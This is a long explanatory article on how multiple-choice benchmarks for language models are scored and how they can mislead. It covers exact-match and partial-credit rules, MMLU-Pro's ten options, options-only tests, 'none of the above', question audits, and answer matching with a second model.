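On five small models without special training in reasoning, Choice Funnel achieved an average exact-match score of 23.5%, compared with 18.9% for asking a separate yes-or-no question about every option. It also needed about 64% fewer calls to the model. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict.

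For anyone comparing benchmark scores, the differences between methods matter more than the remedy. On the same questions, Microsoft's Phi3-7B scored 3% with a single threshold, 25% with yes-or-no questions and 29% with Choice Funnel. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored 9%, 0.1% and 14% with the same three methods. Its yes-or-no score was so low because it answered yes far too often. It accepted 90% of the correct options, but most of the options it accepted were wrong. A low score on a multiple-answer test may therefore reflect the evaluation method as much as the model.

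### Specialists also score low

The models in *SATA-BENCH* date from 2025 or earlier, but multiple-answer questions can still be hard for newer models. In *MMDM* (2026), a test of decision-making, five models answered the same 523 multiple-answer questions, and the best model got 36.9% fully right. The models did best at choosing suitable tools for a task, where each option can be judged separately, and much worse when they had to check whole plans or work out how the options depended on each other. The questions differ from those in *SATA-BENCH*, so the similar scores do not mean that models have stopped improving.

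Unlike those two benchmarks and CyberSOCEval, the Virology Capabilities Test has results from specialists. It comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. The test-taker has to select every correct statement and no wrong ones.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images. Each question has four to ten statements. If seven is typical and errors are independent, the experts judged about 80% of the statements correctly. On two related SecureBio tests with the same marking rule, the median expert scored below 33% on molecular biology and below 31% on dangerous human pathogens, even though the experts answered only questions in their own fields.

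So a real expert can get an exact-match score in the twenties or thirties. The virology figures cannot show how well a good analyst would do on CyberSOCEval, because the questions differ in difficulty and experts fail for different reasons. Some may have faced questions outside their speciality, and some may have had good reason to disagree with the answer key.

Models now score much higher than the virologists. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the questions without images. By late 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on a revised version, the best result among the 13 openly available models Reflection AI compared. On the full test with images, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52%, more than any specialist who had taken it.

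By the same rough calculation, a score of 56.4% corresponds to about 92% of statements judged correctly, against the experts' 80%. The models' lead is real, but exact-match scoring makes it look larger, at 35 points instead of 12.

Reflection AI also cautions that the test does not measure whether a model can do laboratory work successfully or whether its help improves other people's laboratory work. A model that scores 56% may be unable to run any of the experiments that people who score 21% may run every day.

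### Choosing a scoring rule

Partial credit would avoid the harshness of exact match, but it gives marks back to guessers. The table shows what three blind strategies would earn on CyberSOCEval's threat-intelligence questions, assuming six options each:

| Scoring rule | Select nothing | Select one at random | Select everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Credit for each correct decision | 68% | 62% | 32% |
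| Jaccard score | 0% | 17% | 32% |
| Partial credit, but zero after any wrong selection | 0% | 17% | 0.7% |

When a test gives credit for each correct decision about an option, a model earns credit for every distractor it doesn't select. Most options are distractors, so a model that selects nothing can score 68%.

The Jaccard score gives no credit for an empty answer, but it does reward selecting everything. Someone who selected every option on these questions without reading anything would get a Jaccard score of 32%. The small security model scored 51.85%, about 20 points higher. By exact match it scored 19.39%, about 14 points higher than a blind strategy.

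*SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on a type of microscopy, gives partial credit for an incomplete answer but none if the model selects any wrong option. This removes the reward for selecting everything, but it also encourages caution, since a model can collect some marks by naming only the option it is surest of. Caution may suit a task in which false statements do damage. It would suit a security investigation less well, because if an analyst reports only one of four signs of an attack, someone else has to find the other three.

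A balanced penalty can make every blind strategy score zero on average. One of the rules in the dental study gives 1/K of a point for each of the K correct options selected and subtracts 1/(n − K) for each of the n − K distractors selected. Random selections of any size then average zero. With one correct option, the penalty is the same as the schoolteachers' 1/(k − 1) from the first section. The penalty is undefined when every option is correct, because n − K is zero. CyberSOCEval has at least five such questions by its own counts, one on malware and four on threat intelligence.

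Penalties on whole questions achieve less. Another rule in the dental study gives one point for a fully correct answer and subtracts one for anything else. This rule lowered the students' average from 0.752 to 0.504 on one type of question and from 0.512 to 0.024 on another. Each new average is twice the exact-match score minus one, so the rule doesn't change any rankings.

A penalty announced beforehand may lead a model, like a student, to leave questions blank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests this on single-answer questions by telling models about the schoolteachers' penalty and letting them abstain without losing points. But this penalty deters only answers that are less likely to be right than a random guess. With exact match and nine options, there are 511 possible answers, so the penalty would be 1/510 of a point. A test meant to reward abstaining over guessing would need a much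 larger penalty.

One strong statistical argument for partial credit is that exact match discards information. Suppose two models judge 85% and 89% of nine options correctly, with independent errors, and so score about 23% and 34% by exact match. By the formula in the first section, it takes about 130 questions to show that the exact-match gap is more than chance, but only about 70 if each decision is scored separately. This advantage shrinks when errors cluster within a question, because decisions that fail together provide less separate evidence, and it would disappear if each question were either entirely right or entirely wrong.

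The choice of scoring rule can also change which model comes first, as it did with o3 and GPT-4.1. Models with the same score may fail in opposite ways. On *SATA-BENCH*, Llama 3.1 70B and the non-experts both scored 17.9% by exact match. About 90% of the options Llama selected were correct, but it missed many other correct ones. Only 61% of the non-experts' selections were correct. The Jaccard scores, 56% for Llama and 45% for the non-experts, put Llama ahead but don't show that its errors were mostly omissions.

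A wrongly selected option resembles a false alarm in a SOC, which wastes an analyst's time, while a missed option resembles an overlooked part of an attack, which may leave the attacker with a way back in. Two standard measures distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of selected options that are correct, and recall is the share of correct options that the model selected. A model that selects two of four malicious actions and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

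*MuseBench* uses exact match as its main score and also reports precision and recall, which would be sensible for security tests too. Exact match leaves little room for blind guessing, while precision and recall show whether a model selects wrong answers or misses correct ones. Deason and colleagues describe the malware part of CyberSOCEval as a test of precision and recall, but they report exact match and Jaccard, which both combine these two kinds of mistake. If the selected letters were saved, the mistakes could be separated without running the models again.

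## Ten options instead of four: MMLU-Pro and what options give away

Many general benchmarks keep a single correct answer per question and limit guessing by adding wrong options. The best-known example is MMLU-Pro, a 2024 revision of MMLU. The original has four-option questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics, and MMLU-Pro raises the number of options to as many as ten. But a longer list also gives test-takers more text to compare, and comparing the options can reveal the answer.

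### How MMLU-Pro got its extra options

By 2024 MMLU could no longer separate the best models. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, and a year later the leading models of several companies scored 86–87%. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) blamed this partly on the small number of options, because having only three wrong options leaves room for shortcuts. They also thought most questions needed too little reasoning, and some had the wrong answer marked as correct or had no correct answer.

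To remove MMLU's easy questions, the MMLU-Pro team tested eight small models and dropped every question that more than four of them got right, 5,886 out of 13,937. The team then added harder problems from a science and engineering website and from two existing collections. The finished test has 12,032 questions, 57% of them from MMLU.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new distractors, three for each added problem and then six more for every question. Its instructions included a worked example about the structure of the UN Security Council. The correct option is five permanent members with a veto and ten rotating members without one. The three original distractors are a council where all fifteen members have a veto, one with ten permanent and five rotating members, and one where all fifteen are permanent. The six new distractors include a council with seven permanent and eight rotating members,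 and one where only the rotating members have a veto.

In this example, the new distractors remove a clue. Someone who knew nothing about the Security Council could pick the option that has most in common with the others. Among the original four, two have five permanent members, and two of the three with rotating members give them no veto. Only the correct option has both features. In the list of ten, five and ten permanent members appear equally often, as do rotating members with and without a veto, so the same method leaves four candidates.

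GPT-4 Turbo sometimes wrote a correct option when it was meant to write a wrong one. The team had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flag suspicious options and experts check them. They found more than 2,200 correct options marked as wrong, including some from MMLU itself. After the experts removed the faulty options, 83% of the questions still had ten options, and the average was 9.47.

### Lower and steadier scores

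Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, fell from 88.7% to 72.6%, and the small Llama-3-8B fell from 62.7% to 35.4%.

Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4o's MMLU score implies that it answered about 85% of the questions without guessing. At that rate, it would have scored about 86% on the same questions with ten options, a loss of only 2 points. Llama-3-8B lost 27 points, of which fewer lucky guesses would account for 7 or 8. The rest must come from harder questions, from distractors that are harder to rule out, or from both. Wang and colleagues changed the questions and the options together, so we can't tell from their scores how much each change contributed.

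MMLU-Pro separated the models more than MMLU did. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about 2 points on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. Scores also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score on MMLU typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by as much as 11. On MMLU-Pro it typically varied by about 2 points and never by more than 4. This makes results more repeatable, since two teams rarely use the same prompt. Removing faulty questions may have contributed as much to this improvement as adding options.

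When the scoring program cannot find an answer in a model's reply, it picks an option at random, so a model that never gave a readable answer would still score about 10%.

All these scores date from 2024. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues noted that even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could seem to have mastered MMLU-Pro, judging by their multiple-choice scores. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models averaged 63% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 79% on MMLU. The MMLU-Pro average is below GPT-4o's earlier score because the ten include much weaker models alongside strong ones such as GPT-5, so it doesn't show how well the best models of 2026 score. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) makes MMLU-Pro harder by adding still more wrong options.

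### Why examiners prefer three options

Research on human exams, by contrast, supports using fewer options. In 1964 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that three options per question are best, and in 2005 Michael Rodriguez came to the same conclusion in a meta-analysis of 80 years of studies.

Tversky's argument takes the total number of options as fixed. This is roughly the situation in an exam, where students have limited time and every option takes time to read. Suppose they have time for 60 options. The examiner can then set 30 questions with two options each, 20 with three, 15 with four or 6 with ten. An exam can only tell students apart if they can fill it in differently, and n questions with k options allow kⁿ different answer sheets:

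| Options per question | Questions | Possible answer sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1.1 billion |
| 3 | 20 | 3.5 billion |
| 4 | 15 | 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 6 | 1 million |

In general, T options divided into questions with k options each allow k^(T/k) different answer sheets. The logarithm of that number, (T/k) × ln k, has the slope (T/k²) × (1 − ln k), which is zero when ln k = 1. The number of answer sheets is therefore largest at k = e, about 2.72, and the best whole number is three.

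The other reason is that examiners struggle to think of good distractors, and many of those they write attract almost nobody. If no student picks option D, a four-option question works like a three-option question but takes longer to read.

The argument about time hardly applies to models. Wang and colleagues report that a model with 7 billion parameters gets through all 12,000 questions in 20 to 30 minutes. Good questions are scarcer than reading time, and as the first section showed, extra options make a test more precise when the number of questions is fixed. But a distractor that no model would ever pick adds no precision, just as in a school exam.

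### Answering without the question

An options-only test measures how much the options reveal about the correct answer. The model sees the options but not the question, so it should score no better than chance if the options contain no clues.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from such lists and then tested it on lists it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. The two scores look alike, but chance is 25% on one test and 10% on the other. The correction for guessing puts them on one scale, where 0% is chance:

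| Benchmark | Options | Options-only score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |

The extra options in MMLU-Pro lowered the score expected from blind guessing, but on the corrected scale a trained model learned almost twice as much from the longer list.

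The other benchmarks in the table range from graduate-level science (SuperGPQA) to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the model scored 51% without seeing the image or the question. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the common-sense test HellaSwag, consists of questions that untrained models found hard to answer from the options alone. After training, however, Qwen3-4B scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it reached 87%.

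Some clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The correct option lists six components, and each of the nine wrong options lists three. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands in a certain way. The correct option is "0" with no unit, and the other nine are numbers followed by the unit J/K, such as "2.3 J/K".

A difference in style between the human who wrote the correct option and the model that wrote the distractors could explain such cases only in part. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU for which a language model had written everything, including the correct options, and Qwen3-4B scored 61%. Models evidently write right and wrong answers differently too. CyberSOCEval's machine-drafted questions may have contained such clues, and an options-only test would show whether the expert editors removed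 them.

MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain different questions, and the model may have had different amounts of training material for each, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options. The clues in the longer lists are also harder to learn. DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU but learned nothing from the ten-option lists.

The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary models use these clues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when given only MMLU-Pro's answer options, or 14% after correction.

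### Reasoning with the options in view

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much ordinary models gain from seeing the options. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and several sets of mathematics problems, and presented the questions in five ways:

1. The options without the question.
2. The question and options together, with reasoning before the answer.
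3. The question alone, with a free-form answer.
4. The question alone at first, with the options shown only after the model has reasoned.
5. Any of the multiple-choice formats with "none of the above" among the options.

To compare multiple-choice and free-form scores fairly, the researchers used only questions that make sense without answer options and have answers a program can check, such as numbers and formulas.

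Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to write their own answer. Reasoning models gained even more, and nearly all of them scored above 90% when they could see the options.

Part of such a gap is luck, since nobody can guess a free-form answer at random. Raman and colleagues remove it with a measure they call exploitation:

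exploitation = multiple-choice score − [f + (1 − f)/k]

where f is the free-form score and k the number of options. The square brackets contain the first section's formula for a model that guesses whatever it doesn't know. For example, a model with a free-form score of 50% should score 62.5% on four-option questions. If it scores 90%, its exploitation is 27.5 points.

The measure limits how high a strong model's exploitation figure can be. OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the questions correctly without options, so with four options it should score about 83% if it guesses at random on the rest. Even a perfect score would put its exploitation at only 17 points. This is partly why fairly small reasoning models had the highest figures, and why a low figure for o3 would not prove that it makes no use of the options.

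One way a model can use the options is to work out an answer, find that it isn't listed and pick the nearest one. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o calculated the focal length of a lens under water as 26.5 inches and chose the closest option, 25.2, when the correct answer was 35.2. But picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which reasoning models were right with options and wrong without them.

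A model can also discover a mistake when its answer is not among the options. Asked for the force needed to make water boil under a piston, GPT-4o calculated 9.3 kilonewtons, saw no such option and tried again. It still got the question wrong, but an engineer at work would have no list of options to check the first result against.

Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remain a good guide to a model's free-form ability if the model finishes reasoning before it sees the options and then only names a letter. With the options in view from the start, all but one of the models they could test this way did better, even after subtracting what they gained from the options alone. The Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be turned off for the last step, gained the most. Most other reasoning models have no such switch and will reason again once the options appear, so it is harder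 to isolate how much they exploit the options.

These findings cast some doubt on a conclusion in the original MMLU-Pro paper. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their questions require more reasoning. The questions probably do, but some of the 19 points may come from reasoning about the ten options.

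### "None of the above"

One way to make options less useful is to remove the correct one from time to time. Raman and colleagues put "none of the above" in place of the correct option in one question out of k, which is a quarter of four-option questions. In the others, it replaced a distractor. Someone who always picks it therefore scores exactly at chance. (The actual wording was "No other option is correct", because the options appeared in random order.)

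When models saw only the options, this change pushed most scores closer to chance. The lead of reasoning models over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3, partly because reasoning models chose "none of the above" too often. They chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, and their written reasoning suggests that they often suspected a trick question. Without the question, "none of the above" has about a one-in-four chance of being right, whatever clues the remaining options contain.

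When reasoning models answered the question first and then saw a list of options that included "none of the above", they scored 2 to 15 points lower than in the ordinary format. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrongly chose "none of the above" on only 6% of the questions that still had their correct option. But when the correct option was missing, it chose "none of the above" only 58% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option. It may not have known the answers to the questions it missed. On an ordinary test, it could still have scored on some of them by recognising or guessing the correct option.

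"None of the above" is useful for finding out how a model reaches its answers, but it has drawbacks as a permanent part of a test. The exam-writing rules in *BenchMarker* count it as a fault because it can mislead test-takers, and the 56% figure suggests it misleads models too.

### Why two studies seem to disagree

Raman and colleagues also ran options-only tests on MMLU and MMLU-Pro and put the scores on the same corrected scale. Nearly all the models without special reasoning training scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though they still beat chance on it, mostly by 5 to 10%. Reasoning models usually scored lower on MMLU-Pro too, but their MMLU-Pro scores were higher than the other models' MMLU scores. Only two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro. These results seem to contradict the finding that MMLU-Pro's options give away almost twice as much as MMLU's.

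The difference lies in the training. Raman's team gave each model the options without the questions and asked it to choose. Chandak's team first trained its model on thousands of lists of options from the same kind of test, with the correct option marked, so it could learn how that test's wrong options tend to differ from its correct ones. This is like letting a student study years of past papers with the answers marked but the questions blacked out.

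Qwen3-4B's corrected score on MMLU-Pro was 14% without training on the test and 34% with it. The longer lists of options probably contain more clues, but a model without that training can't use most of them.

The untrained figure better indicates how much clues inflate an ordinary score. The trained figure shows how much they could inflate a score if a developer trained a model on similar machine-written questions or repeatedly tuned it against the test, the practice CrowdStrike calls benchmaxxing.

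### Is success without the question a flaw?

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may still be using real knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. All 12 scored well above chance without seeing the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, or 41% after correction for guessing.

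They then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. Some models relied on shallow cues. For example, one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements, noticed what several options had in common or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed at the missing question, its guess matched the real one much more often if it then chose the correct answer (83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU) than if it chose a wrong one (9% and 13%).

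The Security Council options show how this works. Anyone who reads about five permanent members with a veto and ten rotating ones can tell what the question is about, and anyone who knows the Council can then answer it almost as easily as if they had seen the question.

This evidence depends on the traces, which may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked, for example, that another model could predict the answers from the traces and that the traces mentioned clues they had planted. They still treat the traces as soft evidence. They also cannot rule out that the models had seen some questions in training.

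Their argument is convincing as a defence of the questions, but less so as a defence of the scores. An options-only score of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of a test is worthless. Working out a hidden question from ten possible answers takes skill, but a SOC analyst never gets ten possible answers. A model that can reconstruct the question from the options can also use them to recall something it wouldn't otherwise have thought of, so its score will overstate how well it does without them.

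### What repairs fix and what they break

Balepur also led work on *BenchMarker*, a tool that uses language models to find three kinds of fault in multiple-choice questions. It checks whether a question appears online, whether the options contain a shortcut and whether the question breaks any of 19 rules from research on exam writing. It counts the options as containing a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, pick the right one without seeing the question and also guess the question wrongly.

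Under this stricter definition, only 6% of TruthfulQA questions count as having a shortcut, even though the models answered 83% of all the questions correctly from the options alone. The judgements are imperfect, since even GPT-5, the most reliable judge of shortcuts, agreed with human reviewers on 82% of the questions.

The team audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and found faults in every benchmark. Questions from exams written by teachers broke fewer writing rules than those written by crowdworkers or models, but more of them were online, often as study aids. Averaged across benchmarks, models scored about 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 84% on the others. Removing questions with writing faults moved some models up or down the ranking by up to two places, but removing questions with shortcuts changed no ranks.

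The same tool can compare a benchmark with its repaired version. For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it gives these estimates:

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of ten models | 79% | 63% |
| Questions found online | 45% | 24% |
| Questions with a shortcut | 12% | 12% |
| Questions with implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| Questions with a distractor that is actually correct | 10% | 22% |

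MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU, and fewer of its questions are online. But the new distractors are more often implausible, and more often correct, even after the expert review. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but GPT-4 Turbo added the distractor "does not change", which is also correct.

Faults like this make a test harder without testing more knowledge. If 22% of the questions had two correct options, a model that could identify every correct option would still have to guess which one the answer key lists, and would score only about 89% on average. Score differences between models near that level would be a poor measure of their knowledge.

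The shortcut rate of 12% for both tests needs some care, because luck contributes to it. If three models guess independently, at least two of them will hit the correct option 16% of the time with four options, but less than 3% of the time with ten. Luck can therefore explain much more of MMLU's 12% than of MMLU-Pro's, and the equal rates may hide an increase in real shortcuts. (Strong models do not guess independently, so the size of the effect is unclear.)

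Other repairs had side effects too. GoldenSwag reduced the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but the share whose question and options don't fit together grammatically rose from 68% to 79%. *BenchMarker* also told three recent models which rules each TruthfulQA question broke and had them rewrite the questions. The share that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

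### What makes a distractor work

A distractor has to be wrong, but it should look as if it belongs with the correct option. If the correct option has a unit, the distractors need one too, and it helps if they are also similar in length, grammar and content. One ARC question asks which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

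A distractor must also appeal to someone who has made a mistake. The piston question had no option near GPT-4o's wrong answer, so the model tried again. If 9.3 kilonewtons had been an option, the model would probably have chosen it, and the test would have recorded the error.

The easiest way to find such distractors is to collect real mistakes. For several of the mathematics and programming tests that Raman and colleagues used, the wrong options came from incorrect answers that 60 open models had given to the free-form questions. Options in tests of this kind revealed little about the correct answer. Models that saw only the options sometimes scored below chance, which means the clues they followed pointed to the wrong option.

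A security team could do the same by giving analysts or models a log, asking an open question and using their wrong answers as distractors. In the first section's log, someone might confuse the program's call to an outside address with the change that lets it survive a restart. That mistake makes a better distractor than the encryption of documents, which a model can rule out because the log never mentions it. The team could then count how often each distractor is picked and replace those that nobody picks.

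## The same questions without options: answer matching

A test designer can remove the options instead of improving the distractors, have the model write its own answer, and mark that answer by answer matching. Chandak and colleagues compared answer matching with multiple choice and several other methods in July 2025, and other teams have since tested and extended it.

### What the second model does

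The procedure has three steps:

1. The tested model receives the question without options and writes an answer.
2. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the written answer and a reference answer, usually the correct option from the original question.
3. The matcher decides whether the two answers agree, and outputs 1 or 0.

Chandak and colleagues instruct the matcher to ignore whether the answer is true and check only whether it covers everything in the reference. An answer can be more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog". Numerical answers must be within 1% of the reference.

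Under these rules, whether an answer is accepted can depend heavily on how the reference answer is worded. In the first section's example, one model wrote that the malware added itself to the Run key, and another that it created an autostart entry in the registry. A strict matcher may reject the second answer as too vague if the reference names the Run key, but both answers pass if the reference says "an autostart entry in the registry".

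A judge model without a reference answer has to work out whether a written answer is correct, which can be almost as hard as answering the question. A matcher, which has the reference answer, often needs only to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit. There are exceptions. If a question asks for any network with a certain property, for example, checking the property may be easier than comparing the answer with a reference network.

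### One question marked in three ways

The MMLU-Pro question about an expanding gas, whose correct option was the only one without a unit, shows the difference. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen reversibly double in volume at constant temperature. The gas gains 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2 = 2.88 J/K. Its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total change is zero.

Google's Gemma 3 27B left the surroundings out of its calculation. In the multiple-choice version, it calculated 2.88 J/K, which was not among the options, so it picked the nearest, 3.2 J/K. That answer was wrong, but a model that made the same error could have chosen the correct option by luck or by using the missing unit as a clue.

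Without options, Gemma answered 2.89 J/K. A matcher can reject this by comparing it with the reference answer, 0 J/K, which requires no thermodynamics. A judge has no reference answer, so it has to solve the problem first. If it also leaves out the surroundings, it gets 2.88 J/K and marks Gemma's answer correct because the two are within 1%.

### Measuring agreement with the true marks

To compare marking methods, Chandak and colleagues needed questions whose free-form answers a program could mark reliably. They used the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems that also exists in a multiple-choice version. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and took the true marks from a program that recognises equivalent numbers and formulas.

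A simple percentage of agreement can mislead. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, a marker that accepts everything agrees with the true marks 70% of the time. Scott's pi (π) corrects for this:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of the shares that the two markers accept. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The marker that accepts everything scores −0.18, because m is 0.85, which makes chance agreement 74.5%.

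| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Option with the most probable wording, given only the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option verified separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, graded answers far better with the reference answer than without it. Even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the true marks more closely than DeepSeek-V3 did as a judge without the reference. Under multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the tested model got right with options but wrong without them.

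The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first three methods because they ask the question again in a different form, while judges and matchers mark the same written answers as the program that supplied the true marks. Models don't always succeed on the same questions twice, so some disagreement would arise even if the format made no difference. It would be fairer to compare multiple choice with the agreement between two free-form attempts by the same model. But variation between attempts would not explain why 85% of the disagreements are in the same direction.

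### Similar averages, different questions

The result most relevant to CyberSOCEval comes from verifying each option separately. In this method, the model receives one option at a time and marks it correct or incorrect, so it cannot compare the options and pick the best one. It gets credit for the question only if it accepts the correct option and rejects all the others.

Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% by this method and about 52% with free-form answers and a matcher. The two tests were not interchangeable despite these similar averages. With π at 0.43 and both averages near 50%, the formula implies that the marks agreed on only about 72% of the questions. The model got roughly 13% of the questions right only when it verified options and 15% right only when it wrote the answer itself, so the averages were close.

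A model can have either ability without the other. It may be unable to solve an equation but able to check a proposed solution by substituting it. Or it may be able to solve the equation but still get the question wrong by accepting an incorrect solution that looks plausible.

Chandak and colleagues argue that questions with several correct options amount to the same task, because the model has to judge each option separately. If so, a CyberSOCEval score close to a model's free-form score would not show that the model could have written the answers it selected. However, CyberSOCEval shows all the options together, so the parallel is not exact. Nobody has run this comparison on its questions.

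Showing options separately also has problems. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) had four models rate each option from 0 to 100 and took the highest rating as the answer. On MMLU, ties between ratings decided the mark on 5% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the 78 questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone, the models scored 12 to 23 points lower than with ordinary multiple choice.

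### Checking the matchers against people

Most subjects have no program that can mark written answers, so Chandak and colleagues also marked answers by hand. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, and the questions came from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each model answered a different 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, for 800 answers in total. All four answered every GPQA-Diamond question, for another 792.

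Two team members independently compared each answer with the reference, using web searches and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The team measured agreement on the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both conditions.

The larger matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse. Multiple choice and option-by-option verification did worse still. In more than 80% of their mistakes, strong judges such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini marked a wrong answer as correct.

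This shows that matchers can apply an answer key about as well as people can, but it doesn't test whether the key is right, because the people were also comparing answers with it. That matters for MMLU-Pro, where the audit in the previous section estimated that 22% of questions have a distractor that is actually correct. The team's check for questions with more than one answer should have removed many of these, but an error in the key would still lead both people and matchers to misgrade answers.

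### Lower scores and different rankings

Without the options, scores on the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points, and the best models scored about 60%. Lucky guesses explain less than half of this drop. With four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random should score 70%, only 10 points more. The tested models were all available by July 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would score.

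The rankings of the 17 models changed too. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably. Smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, possibly because their developers optimised them for conversation.

The free-form test cost no more to run than the multiple-choice test. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, since they often solved the problem first and then tried to reconcile their result with the list. The shorter free-form answers saved about as much as the matcher cost. With Llama 4 Scout as the matcher, the free-form test was cheaper overall.

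*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in scores but no change in the rankings. Six chatbots answered questions about that day's BBC news, both with five options and without. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without. Random guessing would account for about 6 points of the 16-point drop. The drop was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so removing the options spread the chatbots' scores further apart.

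Rankings are more likely to stay the same when the models differ greatly, as these six did. Among the image-reading models in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL scored 87% and Phi-3.5 scored 79% on one set of questions with options, but without options Qwen2.5-VL scored 30% and Phi-3.5 scored 34%. Falls of 45 to 57 points suggest that many of those questions had other reasonable answers missing from the reference.

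Hanna and Feng tried a compromise in which the model first writes an answer without seeing the options, and a language model then maps it to one of them. GPT-4.1 mini's MMLU score stayed at about 82%, and its choices depended less on the order of the options. But the options may still give some help, because the second model has to pick one of them, so a vague or slightly wrong answer can still be mapped to the correct option.

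### Questions that cannot lose their options

Many multiple-choice questions can't be used without their options. Some refer to the options directly, such as "Which of the following is correct?", and others become too vague. For example, the correct option in CyberSOCEval's process-injection question is CreateRemoteThread. Without the four options, a model could reasonably answer WriteProcessMemory, which can copy code into another program's memory, and a matcher would mark it wrong.

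For the human study, DeepSeek-V3 screened MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions and kept 5,500. The human markers then found 307 of the 800 sampled questions unsuitable. GPQA-Diamond lost about a third of its questions. The losses were uneven, with far fewer questions left in law, psychology and history, so the free-form version also tests a different mix of subjects.

A question that makes sense without its options may still have several distinct correct answers. One remedy is to list them, as *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) does in its test of knowledge about early reading and writing. Its matcher accepts any of several expected answers, and its prompt limits the tested model to three words.

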